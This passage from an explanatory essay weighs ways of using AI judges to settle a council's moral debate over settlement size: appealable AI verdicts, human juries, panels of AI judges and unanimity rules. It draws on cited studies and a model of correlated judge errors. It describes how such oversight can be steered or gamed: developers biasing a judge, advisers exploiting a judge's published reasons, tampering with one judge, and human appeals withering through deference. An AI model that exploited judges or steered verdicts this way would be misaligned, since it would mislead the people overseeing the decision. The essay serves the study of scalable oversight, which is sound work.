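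Whoever trains the assistant can therefore steer the council, perhaps less noticeably than they could with an AI judge, because nobody sees the warnings the assistant doesn't give. The council could have the assistant warn only about mistakes that councillors can confirm for themselves, and let A and B reply to each warning, but this would protect it less against the subtler manipulation that worried Dai.

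### An AI verdict that people can appeal

In the second arrangement, an AI system judges the debate and publishes its reasons. The verdict takes effect after, say, 60 days unless a councillor or resident appeals. If one does, a group of people hears the debate again. People judge only the disputed cases, which saves them a great deal of time.

The judge's developer can still steer every verdict that nobody appeals. Appeals also favour people with the time and money to make them. The landowner could challenge every verdict that reduced his sales, but most of the people who would live in the large settlement don't exist yet, so they can't appeal.

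A right of appeal can also weaken without anyone changing the rules. A verdict on a moral question counts as right here if the deliberator would endorse it on reflection. Suppose an AI judge decides 1,000 debates and gets 200 wrong. At first, people appeal half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the right ones, and the appeal panel decides 70% of its cases correctly. The panel overturns 70 wrong verdicts and 24 right ones, so the number of wrong verdicts falls from 200 to 154.

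Some years later, people have grown used to accepting the judge's verdicts. They appeal 10% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, so the panel overturns about 14 wrong verdicts and 5 right ones, leaving 191 wrong. The judge makes exactly as many mistakes as before, but it seems to have improved because overturned verdicts have dropped from 94 to 19. The real drop could be larger, because a panel that knows the AI verdict may defer to it, as people did with bare recommendations in the experiments on moral advice.

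The council can test whether appeals still work. It could choose some debates at random, have the appeal panel judge them without knowing the AI verdict, and see how often the panel and the AI disagree. It could also slip in a few practice verdicts with obvious faults, such as one that swaps the two populations, and count how many people object. These tests would take some of the time the arrangement was meant to save, but they would also give people practice at judging, which they'd need if they ever had to take over again.

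Publishing the judge's reasons makes an appeal possible. If the judge explains that it gave little weight to the settler at welfare 4, a resident can argue that it should have given more. But the advisers' developers can also learn from the reasons which arguments the judge rewards, which makes judge exploitation easier. The council could limit this by publishing the reasons only after a debate has ended.

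A verdict can also be made reversible. Bentham's Bulldog compares the legal process for taking power back from AI systems to a constitutional convention. They also deny that leaving power with people is obviously the cautious choice, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is a fair point about institutions, but a verdict that the council could legally reverse may still be irreversible in practice. If the council built the small settlement first and later decided that A had been right, the settlement's 20,000 residents would have strong reason to fight an expansion that cut their welfare from 40 to 1.

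### A panel of people

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes a theoretical case for having a jury judge a debate. He argues that if a judge makes systematic mistakes, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. An adviser that knows one councillor can't stand crowds could build its whole case around crowds. To win over a panel of five, it would need an argument that persuaded at least three.

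Voudouris calls juries a partial remedy because they help only when the jurors' mistakes are fairly unrelated. If B finds an argument that misleads most of the jurors, a vote can make things worse, as in the earlier example of five councillors who each had a 40% chance of being right. In that example, a bigger jury would do even worse.

This is a serious limit for moral questions. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists moral blind spots as one reason human judges may make systematic errors, and people who grew up in the same society probably share many of these blind spots. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores a partial remedy, which is to structure the debate so that a large question is split into smaller ones and people answer only those that are not split further. If the method can tolerate a small share of wrong answers, it might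 work well for the council's forecasts, which break up into many questions about water, rents and jobs. But how much a life at welfare 1 is worth would probably remain a single question, and a mistake there could decide the whole debate.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in their 2026 study, using the same factual questions as for single judges.

| How the panel worked | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
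|---|---|---|---|
| People voted | 43.1% | 62.5% | none held |
| People voted, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | none held |
| People discussed the debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting figures count group decisions and the discussion figures count individual people's answers. Only the two voting methods produced statistically significant gains.

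Weighted voting was the most accurate method the researchers tried with people, but most of that accuracy probably came from the debate. The researchers combined the answers of people who had already taken part in the other experiments, rather than recruiting separate panels to vote. After reading a debate, those people were individually right 61.3% of the time. Voting seems to have added about one percentage point to that, and weighting by confidence about four.

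Confidence may be a worse guide on moral questions, so weighting votes by it could backfire. A councillor who has always hated crowds might report a confidence of 95 out of 100 and a careful colleague 60, which would give the first more than one and a half times the second's influence. The advisers would also have a new way to steer the result, because if B couldn't win more supporters, it could make its existing ones more certain.

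Discussion between people, in groups of two to four run by a neutral coordinator, produced no significant gain, though it lasted only three to ten minutes. Discussion with two AI models produced no significant gain either. That result doesn't show how a person and an AI system would do as fellow judges, because the researchers assigned each model one of the competing statements to defend, so the person was hearing a second, shorter debate.

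A panel of five takes five times as much human time as one judge, and whoever selects its members can steer it. If the council drew its jurors by lot from a large population, nobody could choose them for their views on population ethics. But the jurors would still share whatever moral blind spots were common in that population.

### Why more AI judges may add little

AI panels are much cheaper, and Carro and colleagues tested them with three and seven judges. No method significantly improved accuracy over the whole process, and seven judges did no better than three. The researchers gave some judges true beliefs about the subject and others false ones. In half of the panels, most judges had false beliefs, so accuracy near 50% was partly a result of the design.

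In uniform panels, where every judge ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, dissenting judges were more likely to give way during discussion when they were correct than when they were mistaken. When one judge in three disagreed with the other two, a correct dissenter gave way 25.8% of the time and a mistaken one 17.7%, even though the correct dissenters had reported more confidence beforehand. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

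In diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave them different personas, the pattern reversed, and mistaken minority judges gave way more often than correct ones. With seven judges, 27.8% of mistaken minority judges gave way, compared with 11.1% of correct ones. The reversal was statistically significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three. Reading the debate lowered the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3%, a rise that was also statistically significant. The researchers can't say whether the models or the personas made the difference, and a minority of people may not behave in the same way.

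Extra judges help a vote only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured how strongly AI judges' mistakes are correlated, on a scale where 0 means the mistakes are independent and 1 means all the judges are right or wrong together. When the same model judged a difficult set of comparisons several times, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

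The effect on a vote can be worked out with what statisticians call a beta-binomial model. Let each question have its own chance q that a judge gets it right. This chance varies from question to question around an average p, and the correlation ρ says how widely it varies. A majority of three judges is then right with a probability of

3E[q²] − 2E[q³]

where E means the average over all questions, and

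E[q²] = p(p + ρ(1 − p))

E[q³] = E[q²] × (2ρ + p(1 − ρ)) / (1 + ρ)

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If ρ is 0, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If ρ is 0.68, the majority is right only 70.5% of the time (E[q²] is 0.633 and E[q³] is 0.597).

| Error correlation | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 37% | 93% |
| 0.68 | 70.5% | 80% | 75% |
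| 0.95 | 70.0% | 97% | 71% |

The council would be paying for three judges who together are worth little more than one. In the study, this model's predictions were typically within one percentage point of a jury's real accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent mistakes were off by eight or nine points.

For the settlement, the correlation measures how much the judges tend to make the same mistakes about what a councillor would endorse on reflection. Nobody has measured it for moral questions. It could be high if all the judges learned to reject the repugnant conclusion, because they would then all be wrong about any councillor who would accept that conclusion on reflection.

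Using different models should make judges' mistakes less correlated, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have with independent mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries of three different small models, which were given the correct answers and marked responses to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The best single judge was right about 89.6% of the time, and juries improved on that accuracy by only 0.06%. When judges criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own, accuracy fell in every version the researchers tried.

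### AI judges that have to agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests a stricter use of several AI systems. Governments could hand over power only if models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all converged on the same plan, while human and AI investigators checked that the models weren't colluding. This is meant to stop a company or government from using its own AI system to take control. Under the same rule, a verdict in the council would count only if three judges from different developers all reached it.

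Requiring all three judges to agree works well against a single corrupt judge. A landowner who had tampered with one judge couldn't force a verdict for the design that needed more land, though he could block a verdict against it. If the land stays undeveloped whenever the judges disagree, the farmer who rents it cheaply would also have a reason to tamper with one.

Requiring judges to agree is much less effective against a lean that several of them share. The three judges from the earlier example have leans towards A of 0.85, 0.4 and −0.2. If they vote separately on an evenly matched debate, and chance affects each vote independently, they all agree only about a quarter of the time. When they do, they choose A 74% of the time, more than the 70% for the most biased judge alone. The log-odds of a unanimous verdict for A over one for B are the sum of the judges' leans, which is 1.05 here because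 the lean of −0.2 cancels only a small part of the other two.

A unanimous verdict would look impressive even if the judges' mistakes were so closely correlated that their agreement meant almost nothing. The council would need to know that correlation to decide how much weight to give a unanimous verdict, but it couldn't measure the correlation without an answer key, and it would have none for a moral question. It could at least measure how often the judges disagreed, since three judges that never disagreed would give it little more information than one.

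The council should also collect the verdicts separately instead of asking the judges to talk until they agree. In Carro and colleagues' uniform panels of three, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time in open discussion and 54% when the panel had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus lowered overall accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell most in panels that began with a correct majority, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

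The three judges don't have to meet the same standard for both designs. *When Consensus Acquits* describes rules for capital trials in the Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law. A majority of one was enough to acquit, but a conviction needed a majority of two. Judges could switch their votes to acquittal but not to conviction. In disputes about money, a majority of one decided the case either way. The rules for capital trials reflect the greater harm of a wrongful conviction, since a court can't undo an execution.

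The council could likewise require all three judges to agree before it built the large settlement, which would be harder to undo, but only two to agree before it built the small one. If all three judges were fair and the debate was evenly matched, however, the small settlement would win half the time and the large one an eighth of the time, and the other three-eighths of the time there would be no verdict. A's supporters could reasonably say that whoever wrote the rule had steered the council toward the small settlement before the debate began.

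When the judges disagree, the council could pass the debate to a panel of people, along with each judge's reasons. This limits the harm a corrupt judge could do, because its dissent could only send the debate to the panel. But if the three judges with those leans disagreed about three-quarters of evenly matched debates, people would have to judge most of the hard moral questions.
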